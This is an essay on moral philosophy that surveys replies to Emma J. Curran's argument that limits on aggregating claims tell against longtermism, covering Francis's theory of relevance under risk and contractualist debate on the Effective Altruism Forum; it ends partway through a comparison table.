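# Replies to Emma J. Curran's Aggregation Argument against Longtermism

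## What does Curran argue, and what must a reply deny?

Longtermism is the view that improving the prospects of people in the very far future is a key moral priority, usually because so many people may live then. The standard case for it favours the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible benefit multiplied by its probability. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) apply this method to several estimates of the number of future people. Even on the lowest estimate, a hundred trillion, reducing the risk of human extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving a million lives. On that estimate, they judge that spending $100 on preventing an AI catastrophe does as much expected good as saving 100 lives, while spending $100 on antimalarial bednets saves about 0.025 lives in the near future. The AI figure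 is a judgement because they know of no hard data on what AI safety work achieves.

Emma J. Curran grants this arithmetic but disputes that a duty follows from it. Curran argues that anyone who doubts that many weak claims can together outweigh a few strong ones should also doubt longtermism, because each future person gains only a tiny chance of benefit from what we do now. The argument first appeared in October 2022 in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. The journal *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* published a revised version, *Longtermism and aggregation*, in March 2025. A companion chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) covers contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if we cannot justify it to each person it affects.

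### One death against any number of delays

Curran starts from a case called Late Train. A driverless train is heading for a man who lies unconscious on the track. A bystander can pull a lever that stops the train, which will make all of its passengers somewhat late, or leave the lever alone and let the train kill him. Most people think that the bystander must pull the lever, however many passengers there are. (Curran stipulates that the delays have no further costs: no economy collapses, and nobody misses urgent treatment.)

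Yet each delay is a small harm, and with enough passengers the delays may add up to more harm than one death. Curran is willing to accept that the man's death would then be the better outcome, but the bystander must still stop the train. What we ought to do can differ from what would be best, so the enormous expected value of helping the far future does not imply that we ought to help it.

According to Curran, the reasoning that favours the passengers goes wrong by adding up their claims. A claim is a person's moral call on our help, and its strength depends on how much better off the help would make that person. (Curran mostly uses the word "complaint".) The man has one very strong claim, and each passenger has a weak one. Curran gives two reasons against adding the weak claims together, apart from the verdict about the train. The first is the separateness of persons, an idea that goes back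 to John Rawls and Robert Nozick. Harms to different people are not one big harm, because nobody suffers the total, and no passenger endures all the delays that are weighed against the man's death. The second reason, which Curran takes from Frances Kamm, is respect. Someone who weighs a stranger's life against many people's inconveniences has failed to take seriously what the stranger stands to lose.

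Views differ on how far to limit aggregation. Under full aggregation, claims of any size add up, so enough small ones outweigh a large one. Under no aggregation, we compare claims only one against one and act on the strongest. That gives the right answer in Late Train but a harsh one elsewhere, since we would have to save one person from death rather than ten others from quadriplegia. Partial aggregation is a compromise under which claims add up only if each is relevant, meaning strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. A claim to be saved from quadriplegia is relevant to a claim to be saved from death, but a claim to avoid being late is not.

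The London School of Economics philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defended a principle of this kind, "Aggregate Relevant Claims", in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014). In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) traces the line between relevant and irrelevant claims to the limits of permissible selfishness. Morality lets people care more about their own lives than about a stranger's, up to a point. Whether a weaker claim is relevant depends on whether the person who has it could, with all the self-concern morality allows, put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Someone about to become paraplegic may use a scarce medicine on himself and let a stranger die of another illness, but nobody may do that to avoid a headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

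In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, 63.9% gave this pair of answers. Another 31.2% said that no number of cases of either ailment could outweigh a death, and only 4.1% answered as full aggregation requires. Voorhoeve warns that the survey probably attracted people interested in the question, so the percentages are a poor measure of public opinion, but they do suggest that Curran is addressing more than a handful of specialists.

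### Measuring claims when the outcome is uncertain

Late Train involves no risk, but the effects of trying to help the far future are highly uncertain. There are two ways to measure the strength of a person's claim under risk. On the ex ante view, it depends on how much an act changes that person's own prospects before the outcome is known. On the ex post view, we look at the harms people would suffer in the possible outcomes, whoever they turn out to be, and discount each harm by how unlikely it is.

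Curran's working paper adapts an example from the bioethicist Norman Daniels. We have five doses of a drug. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five to live. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease unless we vaccinate each of them with one dose, and we cannot tell which. Ex ante, Bernard has by far the strongest claim, because he faces near-certain death and each of the five faces only a one-in-five risk. Ex post, there is one death on each side. The potential victim among the five is a statistical life, meaning that a death in the group is sure or likely but nobody can say in advance who will die. On the ex post view, it makes no difference that we cannot identify this person.

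If there were only a 60% chance that one of the five would fall ill, the ex post claim for the vaccine would be a claim against death, discounted by 40%. If instead each of the five faced an independent one-in-five risk of death, anything from none to five of them might die, and the claim against each possible death would be discounted separately. The chance of at least one death is about 67% and of at least two about 26%, so the claim of "the second person to die" is much weaker than that of "the first".

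### Catastrophic Risk

In Curran's main case, a philanthropist named Arthur has enough money for one of two projects. He can pay for a treatment for ten patients who will certainly die without it and will almost certainly live with it. Or he can fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all, and Arthur's donation would halve that risk to five in ten million. The expected number of deaths would fall from 100 to 50, so the research would save 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

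This story has no far-future people in it, but it models the choice between helping people now and helping people in the distant future. The model fits only if our influence on the distant future is as slight as Arthur's influence on the catastrophe. If it fits, someone who accepts full aggregation should choose the research. Curran argues that anyone who limits aggregation must choose the patients, however they limit it and however they measure claims under risk.

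| | Ex ante | Ex post, shared risk (the case as told) | Ex post, independent risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aggregation | Treat the ten | Treat the ten | Fund the research |
| Partial aggregation | Treat the ten | Treat the ten | Fund the research |
| Full aggregation | Fund the research | Fund the research | Fund the research |

On the ex ante view without aggregation, Arthur must treat the ten patients, because each patient's claim is about two million times as strong as any one citizen's. The treatment raises a patient's chance of survival from zero to nearly one, while the research raises a citizen's chance by five in ten million. Curran mentions the whole one-in-a-million risk at this point, but on Curran's own definition a citizen's claim covers only the part of the risk that Arthur can remove.

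Under partial aggregation, the citizens' claims together outweigh the patient's if they are relevant. Curran thinks it implausible that they are, and appeals first to the two original reasons for limiting aggregation. Nobody will experience the sum of 100 million small changes in prospects, just as nobody experiences the sum of the delays in Late Train. And it looks disrespectful to answer a dying patient by pointing to a one-in-a-million risk. Curran then derives the Sacrifice Test from Voorhoeve's account. Under this test, a claim against one harm is relevant to a claim against a greater harm only if a person could permissibly refuse to suffer the first harm to spare somebody else the second.

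Curran applies the test to risk with a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. Nobody else is near, and without help the child will probably suffocate. Harry sees no traffic, but visibility is poor, and there is a very small chance that a car will kill him as he crosses. Surely he must cross anyway. If so, a tiny risk of death doesn't excuse leaving someone else to face a large one, and the Sacrifice Test counts the tiny risk as irrelevant to the large one. The citizens' claims are then irrelevant to the patients' claims, just as claims to be spared a headache are irrelevant to claims to be saved from death.

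Curran appeals to Voorhoeve, who considers only decisions in which the outcomes are certain, so her own extension to risk has to rest on the judgement about Harry. She admits that some people feel differently about a more abstract case, in which one saves the child by entering a lottery with a small chance of death. She replies that our judgements about everyday risks deserve more trust.

### Why it matters that the risk is shared

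A longtermist who wants to keep limits on aggregation might now switch to the ex post view, on which it is no objection that each person's prospects barely change. One problem is that someone who takes this view may have to reject a policy that improves everybody's prospects. Curran also argues, more surprisingly, that the switch does not even help, at least with catastrophic risks, in which one event harms a vast number of people together or, far more probably, harms no one.

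In a variant, Catastrophic Risk (independent), each of the 100 million people runs a separate one-in-a-million risk. About 100 of them will die if Arthur does nothing, give or take a few dozen, and about 50 if he funds the research, so he can be practically certain of saving lives. There are then fifty claims against death on one side and ten on the other, all close to full strength. Many philosophers think that, even without aggregation, we should save the larger group when the harms are equal.

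In the original case, either 100 million people die or nobody does, so no possible outcome contains 50 or 100 deaths. On the ex post view there are therefore 100 million claims against death. Curran discounts each of them by 99.99995%, because the donation changes the probability of the catastrophe by only 0.00005%. Each patient's claim keeps almost its full strength, so without aggregation the patients again take priority.

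In the independent variant, the claim of the person who would be the seventieth to die is barely discounted, because there will very probably be a seventieth death without the research and very probably not with it. The claim of the thousandth is worth nothing. In the shared case, the first claim and the hundred-millionth are equally weak. Both sets of claims add up to 50 deaths' worth. Full aggregation depends only on the total, so it gives the same answer in both cases. Curran notes in the working paper that if we could add the claims first and discount the sum, we would be left with roughly 50 claims of death. Under limited aggregation, how the total is spread across the claims matters a great deal.

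The remaining case is partial aggregation on the ex post view, which again depends on relevance. Curran relies mainly on what Arthur could say to the ten. In the independent variant, he could tell them that about 50 other people would have died if he had saved them. He can't say this in the shared case, because he is almost certain that no one else would have died. He also doesn't expect any real person to suffer the harm that the added-up claim describes. The Sacrifice Test also counts against relevance, since I may not let someone die to avoid a five-in-ten-million increase in my own risk of death. This reasoning assumes that we discount claims before we test them for relevance, an order that Curran defends against an objection.

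The argument reflects Curran's general view that a mathematical expectation has no moral significance of its own. It is a useful guide only when it matches what we can reasonably expect to happen, and with catastrophic risks it does not. Two projects with the same expected number of lives saved can therefore call for different treatment. If Curran is right, someone who limits aggregation has no duty to fund the AI research, and is not even permitted to fund it when ten patients are waiting.

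### How far the argument reaches

Curran's argument concerns only beneficence, our reasons to do good for others, and not any reasons of self-interest we may have to care about the far future. It also grants that future people have the same kind of claims as living people. Many philosophers doubt this because of the non-identity problem. Choices that shape the far future also change who will be born, so people in a worse future would not have existed in a better one, and it is hard to see how we wronged them. Curran sets this problem aside to show that future people's claims would be weak even if we solved it, because we have poor control over distant events.

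Curran exempts cases where we have good control over the far future. For example, money left in trust may benefit people far in the future with high probability. On the ex post view, the exemption covers any project that we can reasonably expect to save a life in the far future. Curran treats the existence of such projects as an empirical question.

Some critics reply that Arthur's catastrophe is very unlikely to begin with, whereas many of the dangers that worry longtermists, such as asteroid impacts over a long enough period, may be quite likely. Curran answers that the strength of a claim depends on how much we reduce the risk, not on how large the risk was to begin with. If the citizens faced a one-in-five risk of catastrophe and Arthur could lower it by five in ten million, each would have the same claim on him as before. Curran concedes that people who face a high risk are badly off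 in expectation, and that some moral theories give extra weight to helping the badly off.

This seems right as a point about how to measure claims, but the size of a risk can affect how much of it we can remove. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert at least 1% of AI catastrophes. They very cautiously assume a 0.1% risk of such a catastrophe this century, so the spending would lower the probability by 1 in 100,000. They also cite a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5%, which would make the reduction 1 in 2,000, fifty times as large. A single donor's share of that reduction would still be minute, which supports Curran's argument. But the reduction may not be so small for a government or a large foundation, and nobody has said exactly how small a chance must be before it stops counting.

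### Where a critic can push back

One of Curran's premises is the moral claim that a tiny chance of death is irrelevant to a death that is certain. A critic who denies this can still hold that no number of delays outweighs the man on the track, while letting 100 million small risks count together against ten patients. But the critic then has to explain what Risky Rescue shows, if not that tiny risks are irrelevant. Denying the premise also helps only those who accept partial aggregation, because with no aggregation the strongest single claim wins anyway.

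Another premise is the empirical claim that our influence on the far future is always tiny. A critic could attack it with a single convincing example of a project that gives far-future people a substantial chance of a substantial benefit. But the project would have to be of a kind that longtermists actually recommend, or Curran can add it to the exemption for money in trust.

The boldest reply denies that we should limit aggregation at all. This removes the conflict with longtermism, but it also means giving up the easy verdict about the train because, on this view, the bystander should leave the lever alone if enough passengers would be late.

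## Should a tiny chance of death count against a certain death?

A critic of Curran can accept the verdict about the late train and still deny that a tiny chance of death is irrelevant to a certain one. Tomi Francis (2024) defends this position in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, a Global Priorities Institute working paper from October 2024 that no journal seems to have published since. Francis assumes partial aggregation and cites Curran's observation that both standard ways of measuring claims under risk favour a few certain deaths over a small chance of many. Curran concludes that people who limit aggregation should doubt longtermism, whereas Francis concludes that both ways of measuring claims are wrong.

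The paper opens with a case called Deaths vs Risks of Death. Eight million New Yorkers face a one-in-ten-thousand chance of all dying together, and a hundred Texans face certain death. We know everyone's name, and we can either save the Texans or remove the risk to New York. Removing the risk saves 800 lives in expectation. But as in Arthur's choice between ten patients and a country of 100 million, the larger group almost certainly doesn't need saving. Ex ante, each New Yorker has only a weak claim. Ex post, we must discount each of the eight million possible deaths by 99.99%. Either way, it seems we should save the Texans, but Francis thinks we should protect New York.

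### One identified person against 800 statistical lives

Francis's objection to the ex ante view uses a case in which the deaths are certain but the victims are not yet known. A random draw will select 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die. We can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise die. Before the draw, each New Yorker has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of dying. If a risk that small is irrelevant when compared with Ted's certain death, the New Yorkers' claims do not count and we must save Ted, knowing that 800 people will die as a result.

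Francis then raises the numbers. A random draw will kill a trillion out of a quintillion Andromedans, who are persons with the same moral status as humans. We can either prevent those deaths or save Ted's left hand. Each Andromedan's risk of death is one in a million. If a risk that small is irrelevant to the certain loss of a hand, we must save the hand and let the trillion die.

Some philosophers accept such verdicts. Francis cites Bastian Steuwer, who seems to find the ex ante answer defensible if the draw is truly random and not just unknown to us. Steuwer argues that describing the choice as one in which 800 people die already assumes the ex post view, since we could equally say that eight million people run a small risk. Francis replies that both descriptions are true, and that caring about the 800 deaths does not beg the question.

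Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view, agrees that we should save the 800 and infers that the view covers only part of morality. He thinks we have "reasons of equity", which come from individual complaints and usually favour identified people like Ted. But he thinks we also have reasons to make people better off, whoever they turn out to be, and that these can outweigh reasons of equity and justify saving the 800.

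But these reasons of wellbeing cannot add up without restriction. If they did, as Seth Lazar points out in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, we would sometimes have to prevent headaches and let someone die. Frick recognises that he therefore needs reasons that add up across deaths but not across headaches. Francis answers that an account of such reasons would already be a theory of partial aggregation under risk, one that disagrees with the ex ante view about Ted, and that the reasons of equity would then be unnecessary.

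That conclusion may be too hasty, since equity could still give identified people a little extra weight. But pluralism alone isn't enough to defend longtermism. If Frick's reasons of wellbeing follow the ex post view, they favour the 800 New Yorkers, whose deaths are certain, and still support Arthur treating his ten patients.

### Does it matter how many people share the risk?

The ex post view gets Ted's case right. Its best-known difficulty is that it can oppose policies that are good for everyone in advance. Suppose we can vaccinate 100 million children against a serious but non-fatal disease, and the vaccine carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of death for each child. Every child's prospects improve, yet about a hundred will die. Francis finds this objection persuasive but not decisive, because one could reply that what turns out to be in the children's interests matters more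 than what seemed to be. Another response is to use different models of risk for different cases. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, proposes the ex ante model for cases without real conflict, where people who might end up with opposing claims have a duty to waive them for the sake of others.

Francis's own objection starts from the separateness of persons, the idea that Curran also relies on, and makes it precise with two principles. One is that only individuals have claims. The other is the Individualist Restriction on Claims, under which the strength and relevance of a person's claim cannot depend on how many equally strong claims oppose it, as long as at least one does, or on whether other people's claims can be satisfied along with it. The restriction still lets us add up relevant claims once we have tested each of them separately. (Scanlon's contractualism has a stricter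 principle of a similar name, which also rules out the adding.)

Three lotteries show how the ex post view conflicts with this. In each, we can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. Francis assumes that a broken finger is irrelevant to near-certain death, but that 99 million broken fingers add up to much more harm than one death.

- In Unfair Lottery, Ted holds 99 million of the 100 million tickets and dies if one of them comes up.
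- In Fair Lottery, 99 million people hold one ticket each, and anyone whose ticket comes up dies.
- In Single-Person Fair Lottery, Bill holds one ticket and nobody else holds any.

We clearly must stop Unfair Lottery, because Ted is 99% likely to die. On the ex post view we must also stop Fair Lottery, because it is just as likely that someone will die, so the broken fingers are irrelevant there too. But it is surely fine to let Bill run a one in 100 million risk of death to spare all those fingers. People drive to hospital with a broken finger although each trip puts pedestrians at some small risk of death. So the fingers are relevant when Bill is alone in the lottery and irrelevant when 99 million people are in it, although no ticket holder's risk has changed, and this violates the restriction.

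Michael Otsuka defends the ex post view. He argues that if Fair Lottery goes ahead, someone will very probably die, and the victim will be an actual person. There is therefore a strong claim against the lottery, although we can't yet say whose it is.

Francis asks who could hold this claim. Suppose that Bill's ticket will be drawn. If Bill has a strong claim for that reason, he also has one when he is the only entrant, and what we ought to do then depends on a draw that nobody can foresee. If he has a strong claim only when others have entered too, the strength of his claim depends on theirs. The same dilemma arises for every ticket holder, and nobody else could hold the claim. Calling the holder indeterminate does not help either. Each entrant would definitely have only a weak claim if alone in the lottery, so the restriction implies that each definitely has only a weak claim when others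 enter too.

This bears on Curran's contrast between shared and independent risks. On the ex post view, the claims of the 100 million citizens justify the research only if the risks are independent, yet each citizen gains the same chance of survival either way. In a 2025 article, Curran says ex post claims belong to people picked out by the outcome, such as "the person who would die if not treated". Francis would answer that describing someone this way doesn't add another person to the 100 million. In the article, Curran thanks Francis for comments but doesn't cite the working paper, and seems not to have replied to it since.

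### From statistical lives to shared risks

Francis needs only two premises to show that small risks are relevant. The first is that we should spare 800 randomly selected New Yorkers a given harm rather than spare Ted the same harm, and that the New Yorkers' relevant claims are the reason. The second is the Individualist Restriction.

If each New Yorker's claim is relevant when eight million people are in the draw, it would also be relevant if that New Yorker ran the same risk alone. Suppose the other New Yorkers are then added back with their fates tied together, so that either all eight million suffer the harm or none of them does. Each person's risk is still one in ten thousand, so each claim is still relevant. This is the situation in Deaths vs Risks of Death. Francis concludes that a claim against even a small risk of a harm is always relevant to a claim against the certainty of that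 harm, other things being equal.

Like Curran, Francis treats respect as a test of relevance, but reaches a different conclusion. It does not seem disrespectful to tell the hundred Texans about eight million people who might die, though it may be disrespectful to mention headaches to them.

Curran also relies on Risky Rescue, a case in which Harry must run a tiny risk of death to save a choking child. Francis does not discuss this case, but the story of Ted suggests a reply. Full aggregation also requires Harry to save the child, because one tiny risk is a smaller loss than one near-certain death. His duty is therefore compatible with his risk being relevant but outweighed. Curran uses the Sacrifice Test to infer from the duty that the risk is irrelevant. The test counts a claim as irrelevant if its holder would have to give it up for the other person. If each New Yorker would have to accept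 a one-in-ten-thousand risk to save Ted, then by this test none of their claims counts against his, and 800 people die. Anyone who finds that absurd has reason to doubt that the test works for risks.

### Three kinds of strength

Francis explains how a small risk of death can remain relevant against a certain death but not make a broken finger irrelevant, which may seem inconsistent. The explanation distinguishes three kinds of strength that a claim can have in Voorhoeve's theory. Aggregative strength is the weight a relevant claim adds to the total. Relevance-retaining strength is its ability to stay relevant against stronger claims. Irrelevance-making strength is its ability to make weaker claims irrelevant. Philosophers have usually assumed that a claim that is strong in one of these senses is also strong in the others.

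Francis's theory, the Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance View, measures the strength of a claim in two ways under risk. A claim's aggregative strength and irrelevance-making strength both equal the person's expected loss of wellbeing. Its relevance-retaining strength equals the worst harm the person might suffer, however improbable. We drop any claim whose relevance-retaining strength is too low compared with the greatest irrelevance-making strength on the other side, and then satisfy the remaining claims with the greatest total aggregative strength.

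Francis does not work through Curran's case, but the theory implies that Arthur should fund the research. Each citizen might die, so each citizen's claim is relevant to the patients' claims and adds five ten-millionths of a death to the total. The claims of 100 million citizens therefore add up to 50 deaths, compared with ten for the patients.

| Case | Ex ante view | Ex post view | Francis |
|---|---|---|---|
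| Deaths vs Risks of Death | Save the Texans | Save the Texans | Protect New York |
| Ted or 800 random New Yorkers | Save Ted | Save the 800 | Save the 800 |
| Unfair Lottery | Stop the lottery | Stop the lottery | Stop the lottery |
| Fair Lottery | Spare the fingers | Stop the lottery | Spare the fingers |
| Single-Person Fair Lottery | Spare the fingers | Spare the fingers | Spare the fingers |
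| Catastrophic Risk | Treat the ten | Treat the ten | Fund the research |

The answer to Fair Lottery is the hardest to accept, since someone will almost certainly die so that others can keep their fingers intact. (Joe Horton objects to verdicts of this kind, and Francis defends them.)

A speaker at Oxford's DPhil Seminar in 2023 similarly argued that the standard ex ante and ex post views conflict with longtermism, but that they are implausible anyway and no longer conflict with it once amended. In *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, Lohmar (2025) also separates a benefit's relevance from its absolute size, though for animals rather than risks. Lohmar proposes that a benefit is relevant if it is large enough either in absolute terms or relative to its recipient's capacity for welfare. Enough bees' lives could then outweigh a human life, but headaches still could not. Lohmar's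 proposal doesn't settle Arthur's choice, because a tiny chance of survival is small on both measures unless we ignore the odds when judging relevance.

### Should we judge relevance before discounting?

Curran credits Kacper Kowalczyk with an objection that ignores the odds when deciding which claims are relevant. Kowalczyk suggests reversing Curran's order and asking about relevance before discounting claims by their probability. The citizens' claims are then claims against death, so they are relevant to the patients' claims. We can add them up and then discount, which leaves 50 deaths against ten.

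Curran replies with the example of a new flight path over a remote island. The route would save many passengers a lot of time but expose the island's only inhabitant to a tiny risk that a plane will fall on him. Surely the airline may use it. Yet if we judge relevance before discounting, the islander has a claim against death, and the passengers' convenience is irrelevant to that claim. We could then never impose even a tiny risk of death for the sake of lesser benefits. Curran thinks this would make the ex post view "unworkably risk averse".

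Francis's theory avoids this result. Francis does not discuss the flight path, so this is an inference from the theory, but Single-Person Fair Lottery has the same structure. The islander's claim counts at full size only when we ask whether it stays relevant. When we ask whether it makes the passengers' claims irrelevant, we discount it to almost nothing. The passengers' claims therefore stay in, and enough of them outweigh the islander's. Curran's example shows that we must discount a claim before using it to exclude other people's claims, but not that we must discount it before deciding whether to exclude it.

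An ex post theorist could also judge relevance separately within each possible outcome and then weight the relevant claims by probability. The passengers' convenience is irrelevant if a plane falls on the islander, but it counts in the much more likely outcomes where no plane falls. On this version, the airline may use the route and Arthur should fund the research. Francis describes this theory but rejects it because it gives the wrong answer in Unfair Lottery. The broken fingers would count in the 1% of outcomes where Ted survives, and if there were enough of them, we would have to let him run a 99% risk of death. Steuwer, in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, argues more generally that limited aggregation based on ex post claims leads to a dilemma.

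### Where Francis's theory is weak

Francis calls the Individualist Restriction the crux of the argument, and Lazar rejects the idea behind it. According to Lazar, relevance should follow our duties of rescue, which can depend on numbers. A person might have to give up the chance to save both his legs if that spares enough others the loss of one leg each. Whether someone has a claim at all may then depend on how many people have opposing interests. Francis challenges anyone who drops the restriction to say what is wrong with adding up headaches. Lazar's answer is that nobody could have a duty to give up his life to spare any number of others a headache. But letting numbers matter is not enough to vindicate Curran, who also needs a reason why 100 million small risks should count for less when they are shared.

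Francis's rule for relevance also has a gap. Almost any minor harm carries some minute chance of a grave one. A passenger who is late may hurry down the station steps and break his neck. Since the worst that might happen to him is death, his claim is relevant to the claim of the man on the track, and with enough passengers the delays would outweigh the man's death after all. Curran stipulates that the delays in Late Train have no further harmful effects, but real delays do. Francis could split each passenger's claim in two and let only the risk of death count against the man's claim, but the theory is supposed to give each person a single claim that reflects the overall balance of risks and benefits.

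Another difficulty is that Francis sets no lower limit on the risks that count. Any risk, however small, will therefore outweigh any number of certain deaths if enough people face it. Suppose that a hundred trillion future people, the lowest estimate in Greaves and MacAskill, each had a claim as serious as a claim against death. Lowering their shared risk by more than one in ten trillion would then outweigh saving ten patients.

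Ignoring individual risks below some cut-off would not help. Suppose the cut-off is one in a billion, and a trillion people each run an independent risk of one in ten billion. About a hundred of them will die if we save Ted, yet under the cut-off we should still save him. Ignoring tiny risks only when they are shared would avoid this result but violate the Individualist Restriction. So anyone who accepts both of Francis's premises for populations of every size has to let arbitrarily small chances count.

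Expected value theory has the same problem. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in a paper that Francis summarised in 2022, argue that the alternatives are also unattractive. A theory that never gives up a sure thing for a minute chance of something enormous must either pass up huge potential gains to avoid a slight increase in risk, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) concludes that we should take the minute chance over the sure thing when the potential gain is large enough. Partial aggregation already leads to cyclic preferences in cases without risk, as Francis concedes, so its supporters may find it easier than others to give up transitivity.

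In practice the odds may not be so extreme. Lewis (2022), in "Most*, small probabilities aren't pascalian", points out that people routinely take precautions against risks of around one in a million, as in aviation safety and asteroid defence, and nobody thinks this irrational. Arthur's five in ten million is close to that, but one donor's effect on the distant future could be far smaller.

### Claims of people who may never exist

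Everyone in Francis's cases is alive and has a name, and how we identify them can affect the strength of their claims. Suppose a virus will kill Superman and do lesser harm to everyone else in a city. We know that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne, but not which. If we assign claims by legal name, two people each face a 50% risk of death. If we assign a claim to "Superman", somebody faces certain death. The lesser harms may therefore be relevant when we use legal names but irrelevant when we use "Superman". Steuwer has proposed descriptions such as "the person who loses most", which would bring back the strong anonymous claim that Francis rejects.

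Francis answers with a Coherence Requirement. We must pick out each person who faces a risk exactly once, and the claim we assign must match that person's own assessment of the risk. This fits the thought behind partial aggregation, that we should look at the situation through each person's eyes. But Francis proposes it only for cases in which the people affected have the same information as the person deciding, and leaves other cases open. (Superman, for one, knows who he is.)

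Far-future people fall outside that limit. They have no information when we decide, and once they exist they will know much that we do not. The problem is worst with extinction, because anyone alive in the year 3000 will know that humanity did not die out before then, and so could never assess that risk as a risk to themselves. If humanity does die out, nobody will be there to assess it. One could give a claim to "the millionth person born in the year 3000", but the Coherence Requirement does not settle whether that is a proper way to identify someone. We would also need to decide whether never existing can count as a harm, since on Francis's theory a claim stays relevant because of the worst harm its holder might suffer.

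Curran concedes that future people have claims just as living people do, so Francis can fairly rely on that point in replying to her. But a longtermist who wants to use the theory to defend spending on extinction risk has to argue that future people have such claims.

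## What have effective altruists said in reply?

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the most effective ways of helping others. Some members work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, while others fund cheap ways of saving lives now. Curran's argument bears on how they should divide their money between the two, and they have discussed it mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main website for debate.

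A contributor named Nicholas posted a long summary of the working paper there. In the comments, the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell asked why an unrealised probability should give anyone an ex post claim. In Catastrophic Risk, either 100 million people die or nobody does, so one might think people have such claims only if something bad actually happens to them.

Chappell guessed that the reason was practical, and a reply apparently written by Curran confirmed this. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help anyone decide, but we can think in advance about how we would justify ourselves in each possible outcome. Suppose curing someone's horrid migraine creates a 1 in 100 billion chance that a bystander will die. Unless we discount the bystander's claim, we compare a migraine with a death and leave the migraine untreated.

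Chappell also suspected this intermediate perspective was unstable, and the reply doesn't quite remove that worry. Like Curran's flight path, the migraine case shows that we must discount at some point, but not that we must do so before judging which claims are relevant.

### From contractualism to bednets

The longest discussion followed *If contractualism, then AMF*, a 2023 post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Curran had already argued that ex post contractualism favours people in need today over existential risk work. Fischer and his co-author argue in three steps that ex ante contractualism does too.

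They begin with harms that are certain unless we act. In Scanlon's example Transmitter Room, a technician named Jones is receiving painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of the World Cup final for ten minutes. Contractualists agree that we must free him, even though millions are watching. So preventing a few grave harms takes priority over preventing any number of tiny ones.

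This doesn't rule out all aggregation. Scanlon thinks we should save two people from death rather than one, because otherwise the additional person could complain that we had acted as if he were not there. Fischer and the co-author apply the same reasoning to a choice between saving Nora's life and saving some number of other people from paraplegia. Each additional person slightly strengthens the case for saving the larger group, until at some point we must save it. One commenter replied that this undermines the theory, because if we save Nora, we have noticed the additional person's claim and put her stronger one first, so we aren't ignoring that person.

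The next step concerns small probabilities rather than small harms. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would prevent two deaths in expectation, while helping Amy would prevent only half a death. Rethink Priorities nevertheless concludes that Amy's claim probably wins, just as Jones's does. The claims of a thousand people with a 49% risk each could still outweigh hers.

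Finally, Fischer and the co-author apply this to donations. If money for bednets gives some people a real reduction in their risk of death, and money for preventing extinction gives far more people a comparatively tiny one, then ex ante contractualism favours the bednets.

The second step is the weakest, because it relies on the ex ante view's treatment of statistical lives. On that view, we should still help Amy even if it were certain that exactly two of the 200 would die.

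### People who may never exist

The post also discounts the claims of people not yet born, though Curran's argument doesn't need this. Fischer and the co-author point out that any particular possible future person will probably never exist. A man may produce two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so even one couple has some 700 quadrillion possible children. Each possible person's claim is then vanishingly weak, even if our influence on the future is strong.

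One might answer that we owe a justification to future people, whoever they turn out to be. Fischer and a co-author reject this because contractualism is supposed to explain why we care about morality by pointing to our wish to justify ourselves to others. Most people, they say, have no such wish towards the inhabitants of the far future. But many people don't seem to have it towards strangers in distant countries either, including those AMF's bednets protect. If lack of concern weakens the claims of far-future people, it's not obvious why it wouldn't also weaken the claims of the distant poor.

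A commenter named David made the related objection that he might become many different people in 20 years, depending on what happens to him, and that it would be absurd to treat each of these possible selves as having almost no claim. Fischer replied that someone whose personality changes is still the same individual, so the claim isn't divided among possible selves. That answers the puzzle about David's own future, but not his complaint that contractualists could never justify investments that mainly benefit people not yet born.

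An entry in a 2025 Forum competition for essays responding to a chapter or theme of *Essays on Longtermism* (Tremlett, 2025, *Summary thread*) also discussed future people. It treats Curran's chapter as a dispute about whether future people can have moral status comparable to that of living people. That reading fits her aggregation argument poorly, because she grants that future people have claims and argues only that those claims are weak. The competition had 67 entries (Tremlett, 2025, *'Essays on Longtermism' Competition Winners*), and this one did not win a prize.

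### How large a cut in extinction risk would be enough?

If unborn people's claims are negligible, the case for preventing extinction has to rest on people alive today. Fischer and the co-author concede that if AI is likely enough to cause extinction, and we can do enough about it, then work on AI risk "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism". The danger would have to come soon enough to threaten people now living. But they doubt that most readers think the risk, and their own power to reduce it, are great enough to favour AI work.

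They think the probabilities are much too small for other dangers. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of an asteroid strike causing extinction at one in a million and the highest human-made risk apart from AI at one in 30. They add that people commonly assume we might reduce extinction risk by one basis point, or one in 10,000.

For comparison, a bednet lowers the average recipient's risk of death by at most about 0.6 percentage points. A commenter named Michael, using figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, noted that malaria typically kills under 0.3% of people a year where AMF works and that a net lasts about two years. The actual reduction is smaller, since a net doesn't prevent every malaria death.

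The following comparison is only illustrative. It assumes that the extinction would happen during the person's lifetime and that dying in it would be as bad for them as dying of malaria.

| What we do | Fall in one living person's risk of death | Compared with a bednet |
|---|---|---|
| Give the person a bednet | At most 0.6 percentage points | – |
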